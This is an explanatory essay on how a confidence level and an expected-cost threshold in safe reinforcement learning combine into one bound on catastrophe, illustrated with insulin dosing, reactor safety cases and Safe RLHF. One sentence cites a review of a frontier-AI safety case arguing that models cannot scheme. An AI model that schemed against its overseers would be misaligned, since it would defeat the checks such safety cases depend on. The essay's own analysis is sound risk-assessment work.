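# Bounding the chance of catastrophe in one episode from a confidence level and an expected-cost threshold

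## What a high-confidence safety guarantee says

In reinforcement learning, a program uses the results of earlier decisions to learn a rule for making later ones. If a bad decision could injure someone, the people responsible for the program want some assurance about the rule before they let it run. Researchers in safe learning often guarantee, with confidence 1−δ, that the expected cost of using the rule is at most ε. The user chooses δ and ε, which are easy to mix up because both are usually small and both sound like the chance of something going wrong.

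One example is a program that calculates insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes, who inject insulin before they eat. The program, called a bolus calculator, works out the dose from their blood sugar and the size of the meal, using two settings that have to suit the individual. Usually a specialist makes an educated guess at the settings and revises them at visits every three to six months. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) tested a learning algorithm that uses records of past days to propose a better dosing rule. The danger is too much insulin, which makes blood sugar fall too low (hypoglycemia) and can lead to confusion, coma or death.

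Suppose such an algorithm has approved new settings with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and the patient wants to know how likely a hypoglycemic emergency is tomorrow.

The rule that turns blood sugar and meal size into a dose is a *policy*, and it stays fixed while the patient uses it. An *episode* is one complete run under the policy, here a day. The *cost* of an episode is a number assigned after the day ends, and it is larger the worse the day went. The *expected cost* of a policy is the average cost over all the ways a day under the policy could go, each weighted by its probability. A finite set of days gives only an estimate of the expected cost.

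For a catastrophe the natural choice is an *indicator cost*: C = 1 if the episode contains the catastrophe and C = 0 if it does not. Its expectation is a probability:

E[C] = 1 · Pr(C = 1) + 0 · Pr(C = 0) = Pr(C = 1) = p

Here p is the policy's *failure probability*, so a *threshold* of ε = 0.01 on the expected cost means at most a 1% chance that a day under the policy includes an emergency.

A user can specify an indicator cost just by marking which outcomes are undesirable. In the example on UMass' *AI Safety* page, a plain-language account of the work, a medical researcher looks through blood sugar traces and marks the ones that drop low enough to count as hypoglycemia. The researcher does not have to know which settings cause the drops. The published experiment instead used a graded cost, with heavier penalties for lower readings, and a relative constraint, under which the new policy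 only had to do no worse than the old one. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, gives the variant with a fixed limit in a footnote. There the algorithm guarantees, with confidence 1−δ, that it will change the policy only if the new one's probability of an undesirable outcome is at most ε, a constant that the user sets.

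### Two random draws

Both the data and the patient's future days are random. A different month of records would have contained other meals and readings, and the algorithm might have approved other settings, or none. Even once the settings are fixed, the patient's meals and metabolism vary, so the same policy produces good days and bad ones.

δ belongs to the first draw. Write D for the data, a(D) for the policy that the algorithm returns, and p(a(D)) for that policy's failure probability. The *high-confidence guarantee* is then

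Pr( p(a(D)) > ε ) ≤ δ

where D is the only random thing inside the brackets. The event in question is a *wrong approval*: the algorithm has let through a policy whose expected cost exceeds the threshold. The guarantee puts no limit on how bad that policy is. It may fail on 2% of days or on all of them.

ε belongs to the second draw. For any particular policy, p is a fixed number that nobody happens to know. Thomas and colleagues point out that it makes no sense to ask for the probability that a given policy is safe, because that probability is either 0 or 1. They call the matter "a common point of confusion" and clear it up by imagining many complete training sets. Imagine 1,000 repetitions of the whole exercise, then, each with fresh records. With δ = 0.05, one should expect at most about 50 of them to end with settings whose failure probability is above 1%. In the rest, either p is at most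 1% or the algorithm approved nothing. In any one repetition the patient lives with a single value of p, day after day.

The other example is a program that classifies tumors. A user might call the program safe if it mistakes a malignant tumor for a benign one with probability at most 0.1%, and require that with confidence 1−δ. The 0.1% limits the chance of this mistake on the next patient, while δ limits the chance that the training data produce a program that exceeds the 0.1% limit.

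### The procedure

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *Seldonian* if it meets constraints of this form, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The basic version works like this:

1. Split the data into two parts. In the paper's regression example, 20% goes to choosing and 80% to testing.
2. On the first part, search for one candidate that promises to perform well and also looks likely to pass the coming test.
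3. On the second part, compute an upper confidence bound U on the candidate's expected cost.
4. If U is at most ε, approve the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

For the third step the simplest tool is Hoeffding's inequality. With m independent test episodes and costs between 0 and 1, it gives

U = (average cost in the test) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

Suppose a test runs the candidate settings for m = 20,000 days in a simulator of human metabolism. The team also used a simulator, and the result then applies to the simulated patient. With δ = 0.05, the added margin is √(2.996 / 40,000), or about 0.00865. If there are 26 emergencies, the average cost is 0.0013 and U is 0.00995, so the candidate passes at ε = 0.01, but one more emergency would make it fail. The observed rate therefore has to be no more than about an eighth of the threshold, and even a test without a single emergency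 needs 14,979 days. Hoeffding's inequality requires this many episodes for rare events because it holds for any distribution of costs between 0 and 1. Tests designed for yes-or-no outcomes need far fewer.

This keeps the chance of wrong approval to at most δ. Suppose a candidate's true failure probability p is above ε. The algorithm approves it only if U ≤ ε, which means U < p. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that U falls below p is at most δ. The argument works for whichever candidate came out of the first part, provided that the test data played no role in choosing it.

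That proviso is the reason for the split. Suppose an algorithm tested 27 candidates and took any that passed. If all 27 were slightly too dangerous, each might have close to a 5% chance of passing, and with independent tests the chance that at least one passed would be about 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. The diabetes experiment in the 2017 version had 27 candidates. Instead of using the split, its algorithm divided δ by 28, with one share for each candidate and one for the old policy, so that all the bounds held at once. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) divides δ among its candidates in the same way, motivated by the case of a warehouse robot that must avoid collisions with robots it does not control. *SNPL* (2025) keeps the split, in a version for policies with several outcomes at once.

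The records usually come from the old policy, so a plain average of their costs would estimate the old policy's expected cost rather than the candidate's. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each recorded episode by how much more or less likely the candidate would have been to take the same actions, a technique called importance sampling. The weighted average is correct in expectation, but a few heavily weighted episodes can dominate it, so a useful bound requires more data.

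Bounds like Hoeffding's require so much data that Thomas and colleagues often use Student's t-test in the third step instead. They call the result *quasi-Seldonian* because the confidence level then holds only approximately. In a synthetic regression problem in the 2017 version, the Hoeffding algorithm needed around 500,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time, while the t-test algorithm needed around 1,500. Despite the approximation, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never chose a policy that made low blood sugar more common in 200 trials of the diabetes simulation, while a similar algorithm without the constraint often did.

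The t-test is a poor choice for rare catastrophes, though, because its margin is proportional to the spread of the costs in the test sample. If ten test episodes contain no catastrophe, the spread is zero, U is zero, and the candidate passes at any ε. A policy that fails one time in ten gets through ten independent episodes without a failure 35% of the time. At a threshold of 5%, the test would therefore wrongly approve that policy at least 35% of the time, even with a nominal δ of 0.05.

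### When the algorithm approves nothing

A Seldonian algorithm returns No Solution Found when it has too little data or when no policy can meet the requirements. The user then uses a *fallback*, normally the policy already in place. Thomas and colleagues write each constraint as g ≤ 0 (for an indicator cost with a fixed limit, g = p − ε) and define g to be at most 0 for No Solution Found, so returning it counts as safe by convention.

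The convention is harmless in their own diabetes experiment, because the constraint only required the new policy to be no worse than the old one, and keeping the old policy always satisfies that. With a fixed limit, the convention is safe only if the old policy meets the limit, which the test doesn't check. In the 2017 simulation, the specialist's initial range of settings included some that caused frequent hypoglycemia, so a patient returned to that range could easily exceed a limit of one emergency in a hundred days. Thomas and colleagues also concede that the approach may not be viable when someone has to make a new decision and has no existing policy to return to.

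The convention also affects what δ counts. An algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would satisfy the guarantee trivially, as they note. More worryingly, an algorithm can satisfy it even when many of the settings it approves are unsafe. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 repetitions end without an approval, and that 40 of the remaining 100 end with settings that fail on more than 1% of days. Wrong approvals then make up 4% of all repetitions, which is within δ = 0.05, but 40% of the approved settings are too dangerous. δ therefore doesn't limit the chance that an approved policy is unsafe.

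### Two misreadings

Under the guarantee, the algorithm has at most a δ chance of returning a policy that breaks the constraint. The chance that the next episode goes wrong can be much higher. If a user sets ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, a policy that fails one time in five meets the threshold, so approving it is not an error, but the next episode is safe with probability 80%, not 99%. Informal descriptions can lead people to read 1−δ as the chance that the next episode is safe. UMass, for example, describes δ as the largest probability with which the algorithm will "produce undesirable behavior", which is right only if that behavior means returning a policy that breaks the constraint, rather than an emergency on a particular day. The patient's chance of an emergency tomorrow depends on both the draw of the data and the draw of the episode, and is at most ε + δ − εδ, which is 5.95% for ε = 0.01 and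 δ = 0.05.

The other misreading is that every episode has a cost of at most ε. With an indicator cost, which is either 0 or 1, a limit of 0.01 on every episode would rule out catastrophes altogether. But a policy with p = 0.01 meets the expected-cost threshold exactly, and it averages 3.65 days with an emergency over a year of daily use.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is unusually clear about what its guarantee covers. Its algorithm learns while the system is running, so it needs a guarantee for every policy it tries, and it does not use a split and a test. It draws many plausible models of how the system responds to actions and accepts only policies whose expected cost stays below a slightly tightened threshold in all of them. The cost of an episode is the sum of the costs of its steps, and the paper's threshold d corresponds to ε. An appendix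 explains that the constraint applies to the expected total cost and is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d". With probability at least 1−2δ over the randomness of learning and of drawing the models, the constraint holds at once for the policy of every episode and for the final one.

The 2 appears because two things can go wrong, each with probability at most δ. The true system may lie outside the range estimated from the data, or none of the sampled models may be close enough to it. A 95% confidence level therefore requires δ = 0.025. The theorem also assumes normally distributed noise, a known limit on how far the true system can differ from an initial model, and at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, for every system within that limit.

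Vignola and colleagues tested the approach on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tires, with the energy lost in collisions as the cost. The car stayed within its limit throughout learning. However, they replaced the statistical model in the theorem with an ensemble of neural networks, so the theorem does not cover this result. The result is also based on three runs.

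## Combining confidence and threshold into one probability

In the insulin example, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and the patient's only worry is that the algorithm will approve new settings and an emergency will happen tomorrow. The chance of both is at most 5.95%, which we can derive by considering wrong and correct approvals separately.

Let A be the event that the algorithm approves a policy, F the event that the next episode is catastrophic, and w the probability of a wrong approval. Under the high-confidence guarantee, w ≤ δ.

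Nothing in the guarantee limits how often a wrongly approved policy fails, so the derivation has to allow for failure every time. A wrong approval followed by a catastrophe therefore has probability at most w. After any other approval, the policy's failure probability is at most ε. Such approvals have probability at most 1 − w (less if the algorithm sometimes approves nothing), so they contribute at most (1 − w)ε. Adding the two parts gives

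Pr(A and F) ≤ w + (1 − w)ε = ε + w(1 − ε)

Nobody knows w, only that it is no larger than δ. The right-hand side grows with w, because ε is below 1, so it is largest at w = δ:

Pr(A and F) ≤ δ + (1 − δ)ε = ε + δ − εδ

This is the *combined bound*. The step with w is needed because 1 − δ is the smallest possible probability of avoiding a wrong approval, so the second part can exceed (1 − δ)ε. If the algorithm never makes a wrong approval, the second part can be as large as ε, and the total stays within the bound only because the first part is zero. Shifting probability from correct approvals to wrong ones replaces a risk of at most ε with a risk of up to 1, so in the worst case the probability of a wrong approval is δ.

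The derivation also assumes that the next episode is drawn independently of the records, under the approved policy. This fails if a patient who was ill when the records ended is still ill in the next episode, because the records then contain information about that episode that the policy's failure probability leaves out.

The bound is exact if the algorithm always approves a policy, and that policy has p = ε with probability 1 − δ and p = 1 with probability δ. With the patient's numbers, 10,000 repetitions, each with fresh records and one day of use, would produce on average 500 emergencies from the 500 wrong approvals and 95 from the 9,500 correct ones. The total is 595 emergencies, or 5.95%. Since this case satisfies the guarantee, no smaller bound can follow from ε and δ alone.

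The combined bound also equals 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − δ), which is the formula for the chance that at least one of two independent events with probabilities ε and δ happens, although the derivation doesn't assume independence. The same product appears in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), which studies classifiers that return a set of possible labels. If we have confidence 1 − δ that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, then overall it contains the true label with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ε). The paper derives this by assuming that the set never contains the true label in the remaining δ of cases, and notes that in practice the set often does much better.

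The analysis so far concerns days under an approved policy. The 5.95% bound also covers days under the fallback, which is the old settings, as long as those settings fail on at most 1% of days, because every outcome except a wrong approval then carries a risk of at most ε. If the old settings fail on 8% of days, an algorithm that almost never approves a policy leaves the patient with a risk near 8%.

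### The larger number dominates

| Threshold ε | δ | Combined bound | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0595 | 1 in 17 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01099 | 1 in 91 |
| 0.000001 | 0.05 | 0.05000095 | 1 in 20 |

The combined bound is at least the larger of ε and δ and at most their sum, so it is at most twice the larger one. When the two differ by a factor of ten or more, the smaller one raises the bound by at most 10% above the larger.

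In the last row, the threshold is one in a million and the bound is still 5%. Lowering the threshold to zero would reduce the bound by less than 0.000001, while halving δ would halve it. A 95% confidence level therefore cannot by itself support the claim that the next episode has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. To support that claim, δ would also have to be below one in a million, which means a confidence level above 99.9999%.

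Someone who knows only ε and δ cannot rule out that the procedure approves a disastrous policy one time in twenty. The 5% accounts for that possibility. It is not an estimate of the risk, and the approved policy may well be as safe as the threshold requires.

### The bound in safety cases

Safety engineers reached the same formula from a different kind of evidence. A *safety case* is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It often relies on an expert's judgment of software, such as the program that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Each time the program has to act is called a *demand*, which corresponds to an episode.

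Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who will state only that the failure probability p is below ε, with confidence 1 − δ. (They call ε the "claim" and δ the "doubt", and write them as y and x.) If the expert could give a full probability distribution for p, its mean would be the chance of failure on the next demand. Many distributions fit the expert's one statement. Moving all the probability below ε up to ε, and all the probability above ε up to 1, gives the distribution with the highest mean, (1 − δ)ε + δ. This is the two-point distribution that makes the combined bound exact.

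*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out to check a way of arguing that had been used in real safety cases. One example is Sizewell B, a British reactor licensed in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted that. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that people were reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴, so 10⁻³ was cautious enough to treat as the true value. It was unclear how confident they were, or how the remaining doubt should be handled.

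With the combined bound one can work out how confident they needed to be. To keep the bound at a required level r, the doubt can be at most

δ = (r − ε) / (1 − ε)

For r = 10⁻³, Bloomfield and colleagues give three pairs:

| Doubt δ | Claim ε | What the expert has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³ | The failure probability is certainly no more than 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻³ | 0 | With 99.9% confidence, the system never fails |
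| about 0.0009 | 10⁻⁴ | With 99.91% confidence, the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ |

The last pair is the Sizewell argument. A claim ten times stronger than the requirement allows only 0.09% doubt, and even a claim of perfection allows only 0.1%. Bishop and colleagues open with an even bolder informal argument, in which someone is 99% confident of 10⁻⁵ and concludes that 10⁻³ is certain. These beliefs alone don't support that conclusion, because the bound they give is 0.01001, about ten times too high.

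Bloomfield and colleagues call this reasoning "unforgiving". If the requirement were 10⁻⁵, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence, and they doubt that any expert would claim that much or that anyone would believe it. Bishop and colleagues call the bound "very conservative" and, when it rests on prior beliefs alone, too conservative to be useful in practice. They attribute this to the formula's symmetry, since doubt counts exactly as much as the claimed failure probability and is usually much larger in realistic cases. Their results improve quickly once the system has run for a while without failing.

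An experiment in the 2007 paper gives some idea of how much higher the bound is when experts state only a confidence level and a threshold, rather than their full distribution. Twelve safety specialists judged the failure probability of a safety system after a presentation, further information and a group discussion. Three thought it was very high. The others were about 90% confident that it was below 0.01, and the mean of their distribution was about 0.01. If they had stated only δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the combined bound would have been 0.109, about eleven times that mean. But since three of the twelve disagreed, it is hard to see how such a group could justify 99.91% confidence in any threshold.

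Knowing more about the bad case would tighten the bound. Bloomfield and colleagues mention an expert who is sure they are not wrong by more than a factor of 100. The chance of catastrophe in the bad case is then at most 100ε instead of 1, and the bound becomes (1 + 99δ)ε. For ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, that is about six in a million instead of 5%. They add that such an assumption is harder to defend. It would also have to come from outside the guarantee.

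Developers of advanced AI systems now write safety cases too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) treats the belief that a deployed system will be safe as a function of the probability of safety stated in the claim and the confidence in the argument for the claim, but it does not specify the function. If we read the confidence as the probability that the claim is true, the combined bound gives a minimum of (1 − ε)(1 − δ) for the belief that the system will be safe.

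That helps with a choice they describe between a very strong claim held with less confidence and a weaker claim held with more. A developer who is 95% confident that there is no risk at all gets a bound of 5%. One who is 99% confident that the risk is at most 1% gets 1.99%, so the weaker claim is better. But high confidence is difficult to reach. For a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with only seven components, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each component to get 95% for the whole. Some safety cases give no confidence level. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no analysis in that safety case of how much confidence its claims needed.

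### A system that may have no faults

Sometimes an expert thinks that a system might be perfect, with p = 0. Both the 2007 and the 2011 paper refine the bound for this. If the expert's probability of perfection is p₀, the worst distribution puts p₀ at zero, δ at 1 and the remaining 1 − δ − p₀ at ε. Its mean is

δ + (1 − δ − p₀)ε = ε + δ − (δ + p₀)ε

which is lower than the combined bound by p₀ε. When δ is the larger number, this is almost nothing. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, with ε = 0.0005 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.010495 without any belief in perfection. With p₀ = 0.5 it is 0.010245, and with p₀ = 0.9 it is 0.010045. It can never go below δ, since perfection only removes risk from the part of the distribution that was already good.

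The refinement matters more when the threshold is the larger number. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and p₀ = 0.9, the bound falls from 0.01099 to 0.00199.

Arguing that a system is perfect takes different evidence from arguing that it rarely fails. Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert who points to simple functions, a simple design and some formal verification, and concludes that the designers may have got everything right. They think real experts would be more comfortable saying this than saying that a system is too complex to be correct but fails extremely rarely. Test results alone cannot supply p₀, because a policy that fails once in a billion episodes would almost always produce the same clean record as a perfect one. Arguing for p = 0 also seems hard in the insulin example, where the patient's meals and metabolism vary from day to day.

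Possible perfection lowers the bound much more in a backup than in a single system. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider a system with two channels, either of which can do the job, where the second is simple enough to be possibly perfect. They build on an earlier result that the system's failure probability is at most the first channel's failure probability times the probability that the second is not perfect. If these are 10⁻³ and 0.1, the bound is 10⁻⁴. A 90% chance that the backup is perfect cuts the bound to a tenth, whereas the same chance in a single system only subtracts 0.9ε.

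### Long-run frequency or degree of belief

In the insulin example, δ comes from a sampling procedure, so the combined bound applies to a long-run frequency. If many patients went through the whole procedure, each with fresh records and one day of use, at most 5.95% should get new settings and then have an emergency on that day.

This makes the combined bound an *average guarantee*, meaning that it averages over both the data and the next episode. It is weaker than the high-confidence guarantee it was derived from. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) describes how an average guarantee can hold even when a substantial share of training sets produce a predictor that is almost certain to fail, as long as the rest produce one that almost never does. Here, the 5.95% bound alone does not rule out settings that fail every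 day in 5.95% of repetitions, whereas knowing ε and δ separately also guarantees that no more than 5% of repetitions end with settings above the 1% limit.

*Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) concludes that an average guarantee suits a single prediction, while a guarantee with two separate levels suits a model that will make many predictions. A patient who will use the settings for years should therefore keep both numbers, not just the single probability that combines them.

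Bloomfield and colleagues instead treat every probability as a degree of belief, so δ measures an expert's doubt about one particular system. Because the probability describes what the expert knows, Thomas and colleagues' objection that a given policy is either safe or not doesn't apply. The combined bound is then the highest probability, consistent with the expert's statement, that the system fails on the next demand.

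The two kinds of δ can have almost the same value. Bishop and colleagues state that after 4,602 demands without a failure, one can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻³. That number matches a calculation that treats every value of p as equally likely beforehand. A test that controls the long-run rate of wrong approvals uses no prior belief and needs 4,603 demands. Either way, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, so the combined bound is 0.01099. But the first δ depends on a prior belief that someone could dispute, and the second describes the test rather than this particular system.

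A bound based on an expert's beliefs is also only as reliable as the expert. If experts who say they are 99% confident are wrong one time in ten, the systems they approve may fail far more often than the bounds imply.

The expert doesn't have to believe in the two-point distribution. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) points out that the expert's beliefs are the constraints, such as the pair of δ and ε, and that the worst-case distribution is the most pessimistic way of filling in the rest. That distribution is the worst case only for a particular question and particular evidence. After a single success, for example, p = 1 is impossible. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a paper on autonomous vehicles, warns that using the worst case for one question to answer another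 leads to unjustified optimism.

### Approved and fails, or fails given approval

A patient who has just received new settings knows that the algorithm approved them. The relevant probability is then the probability of an emergency *given* approval, which the combined bound doesn't limit. It equals the probability that the settings are approved and an emergency occurs, divided by the probability of approval, Pr(A).

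In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 repetitions ended with an approval, and 40 of those approvals were wrong. Suppose the 40 bad policies fail every day and the 60 good ones fail on 1% of days. The expected number of emergencies on the first day of use is then 40.6. That is 4.06% of all repetitions, which is within the 5.95% bound, but 40.6% of the repetitions in which a patient received new settings.

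The same derivation as before, with Pr(A) in place of 1 as the total probability of approval, gives

Pr(F given A) ≤ ε + (1 − ε)δ / Pr(A)

as long as Pr(A) is at least δ. If the algorithm always approves something, this is the combined bound again. If it approves one time in ten, the limit for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 is 50.5%. And if it approves less often than δ, every approval could be wrong and there is no useful limit. One patient's records do not reveal Pr(A), though a developer could estimate it by repeating the whole exercise in a simulator.

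Product inspectors have long had names for these probabilities. *Evaluation of measurement data*, a 2012 guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), defines the *specific consumer's risk* as the probability that a particular accepted item does not meet its specification. The *global consumer's risk* applies before anyone has measured the item. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, adapt the scheme to batches that an inspector accepts or rejects after testing a sample. A batch is bad if its share of defective units is above a limit, much as a policy is bad if its share of catastrophic episodes is above ε. They define the global risk as the probability that a batch is bad and the inspector accepts it, and the specific risk as the probability that the batch is bad given the sample result.

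An older industrial standard uses the probability that the inspector accepts a batch, given that the batch is bad. The δ of a test is the same kind of probability. Göb and colleagues consider such a number useful for designing an inspection but useless during one, since the inspector doesn't know whether the batch is bad. The specific risk is the one to use once the sample result is known, but it requires a prior distribution for batch quality, from either past records or experts.

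If we knew roughly how often the algorithm's candidates are dangerous, we could calculate the chance that an approved one is dangerous. An expert's doubt about a system already includes a judgment of how common dangerous candidates are, so a combined bound based on that doubt applies directly to that system, provided the expert formed the doubt after seeing the test result.

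## Converting costs that do not simply mark failure

The combined bound, ε + δ − εδ, is a probability only if ε is also a probability. That is true for an indicator cost, but not for many other costs. Suppose a patient's algorithm uses a graded cost, as in the diabetes experiment, that assigns a few points to a slight dip and at least 100 to an emergency. If it approves new settings with ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives exactly 1, as if an emergency were certain. If the clinic counted in tenths of a point, ε would be 10 and the formula would give 9.91, even though the chance of an emergency would be the same.

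The derivation used ε only to limit how often a correctly approved policy fails. If q is that limit, the chance that the algorithm approves a policy and the next episode is catastrophic is at most q + δ − qδ, however cost is defined. We therefore need to derive q from the bound ε on expected cost.

| Cost of an episode | Limit q on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 for a catastrophe, 0 otherwise | ε |
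| Never negative, and at least c in a catastrophe | ε/c |
| Never below −L, and at least c in a catastrophe | (ε + L)/(c + L) |
| Number of unsafe steps, if a single one is a catastrophe | ε |
| The same number, with an unsafe step at time t counting only γᵗ, up to time T | ε/γᵀ |
| Can be negative, with no lower limit | none |

If q comes out at 1 or more, the expected cost does not limit the failure probability at all.

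### Costs that are never negative

If no day can cost less than zero and the average is at most 1 point, only so many days can cost 100. Markov's inequality makes this exact. Let I be 1 if the cost C of an episode is at least c, and 0 if it is lower. Then in every episode

c · I ≤ C

because the left side is c when the cost reaches c, and 0 when it doesn't, and C is never below 0. Taking expectations of both sides gives c · Pr(C ≥ c) ≤ E[C] ≤ ε, and therefore

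Pr(C ≥ c) ≤ ε/c

With q = ε/c, the combined bound is ε/c + δ − δε/c, which is slightly less than ε/c + δ. The bound is useful only if ε is below c. For the patient, c = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, so q is 0.01 and the bound is 0.0199, or about 2%. The bound is the same whether the clinic counts in points or tenths of a point, since ε and c scale by the same factor.

Markov's inequality is exact when every episode costs either 0 or c. The patient's slight dips make it loose because they add to the average cost without being emergencies. If we know that every day costs at least 0.9 points, we can subtract 0.9 from every cost before applying the inequality. Then q = (1 − 0.9)/(100 − 0.9), or about 0.001, a tenth of the earlier figure.

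The looseness can also rule out good policies. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, simulated a power grid with a battery. The cost of an episode was the total overload on the transmission lines, with later overloads counting less, and they wanted it to exceed 0.3 in at most 15% of episodes. (They call this 15% limit δ, but it corresponds to q here because it bounds the failure probability.) By Markov's inequality, an expected cost of at most 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 is enough. Some policies with a higher expected cost also met the 15% limit, including the best policy available. Its score for operating benefit was 4.464, compared with 4.455 for the best policy that met the expected-cost condition. The loss is tiny here, but Markov's inequality does not guarantee that it will be small in general.

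Sometimes the quantity of interest is the expected cost itself, as when a hospital sets money aside for claims. Averaging it over both the data and the next episode works like the combined bound, except that a wrongly approved policy can now do more than fail every time. If no episode costs more than B, the average is at most

(1 − δ)ε + δB

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 1.99 if B = 100 and 100.99 if B = 10,000. In the second case, nearly all of the bound comes from the 1% chance of a wrong approval. Without B there is no bound, because the guarantee allows a wrongly approved policy to have any expected cost, even a billion.

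The bound on the chance of an emergency doesn't have this problem. It stays at 0.0199 even if some emergencies cost 10,000, as long as we apply Markov's inequality to the correctly approved policies first and then account for δ. If we account for δ first, the bound is 100.99/100, which is useless because it is above 1.

### Costs that can be negative

Suppose an episode has a cost of +1 if it does harm and −1 if it does not, and a policy does harm in 30% of episodes. Its expected cost is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so it passes a test for an expected cost of at most 0 even though it does harm that often. The proof of Markov's inequality fails here because it requires C to be at least 0 when no catastrophe happens.

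The proof still works if the cost has a known lower limit. If the cost is never below −L, then C + L is never negative, and Markov's inequality gives q = (ε + L)/(c + L). For costs of +1 and −1 and a threshold of 0, q is (0 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 50%, so passing the test shows only that at most half of the episodes do harm. A larger credit for a good episode weakens the conclusion further. With a credit of up to 10 and a harm of 1, q is 10/11.

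Signed costs are common in language model training. In Safe RLHF (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), for example, a developer first trains a *cost model*, a neural network that scores how harmful an answer is, and then trains the language model to be helpful while keeping its average score at or below zero. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which introduced the method, estimates this average during training from a moving average of the scores.

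Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem "safety compensation". In their example, one answer scores −10 and another +5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes although half of its answers are unsafe. They also measured the effect in two small language models, counting an answer as unsafe if its score was above zero:

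| Model | Training | Mean score | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | before safety training | 6.24 | 56.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% |
| Alpaca-7B | their method | −13.85 | 3.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | before safety training | 7.51 | 58.4% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B | their method | −12.43 | 8.5% |

Both Safe RLHF models have expected costs far below a threshold of zero, yet one of them still gives an unsafe answer almost a quarter of the time. These rates also depend on the cost model being accurate. When GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts, it rated only 51% of the Safe RLHF Alpaca's answers as safe, and 72% of those from the new method.

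Peng and colleagues replace each score C with max(C, 0), so that a very safe answer can't lower the average. That makes the cost non-negative, and Markov's inequality applies again. The bound is still weak for mildly harmful answers. If the average of max(C, 0) is at most 0.1, at most 1% of answers can score 10 or more, but every answer could score 0.1.

### Counting unsafe steps

Robots usually incur costs step by step. A natural choice is to charge 1 for every step that the robot spends in an unsafe state, such as too close to a person, and add up the charges. If N is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, Markov's inequality with c = 1 gives

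Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ ε

so the expected count limits the chance of any unsafe step. Once the limit on the count is 1 or more, it permits a policy that has exactly one unsafe step in every episode. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object to the usual constraints on total cost for this reason, since even a policy that breaks the safety rule in every episode can satisfy them.

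The expected count can also make a policy look more dangerous than it is, because unsafe steps tend to come together. A robot that strays into a forbidden area may take a second to get out. If each failing episode contains 50 unsafe steps and the expected count is 0.5, the failure probability is 0.5/50, or 1%, while the bound from the count alone is 50%. To use the lower figure as a bound, a developer has to know that failing episodes contain at least 50 unsafe steps, which amounts to setting c = 50. A developer who knows the expected count can estimate the failure rate from an average of 50 unsafe steps per failing episode, but that average has to be for the policy in question, because a new policy may fail more briefly and more often.

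*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) shows how strict a limit on the *share* of unsafe steps has to be. In an episode with T + 1 steps, the expected share must be at most ε/(T + 1) to guarantee a failure probability of at most ε. For 1,000 steps and ε = 0.01, that is one step in 100,000. Requiring only that 99% of steps be safe would allow an average of ten unsafe steps per episode, so every episode could end in failure.

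### Discounting

Reinforcement learning algorithms often discount future costs, multiplying a cost at time t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. An unsafe step at the end of an episode then counts γᵀ, and earlier ones count more. A failing episode therefore has a discounted cost of at least γᵀ, and Markov's inequality gives q = ε/γᵀ.

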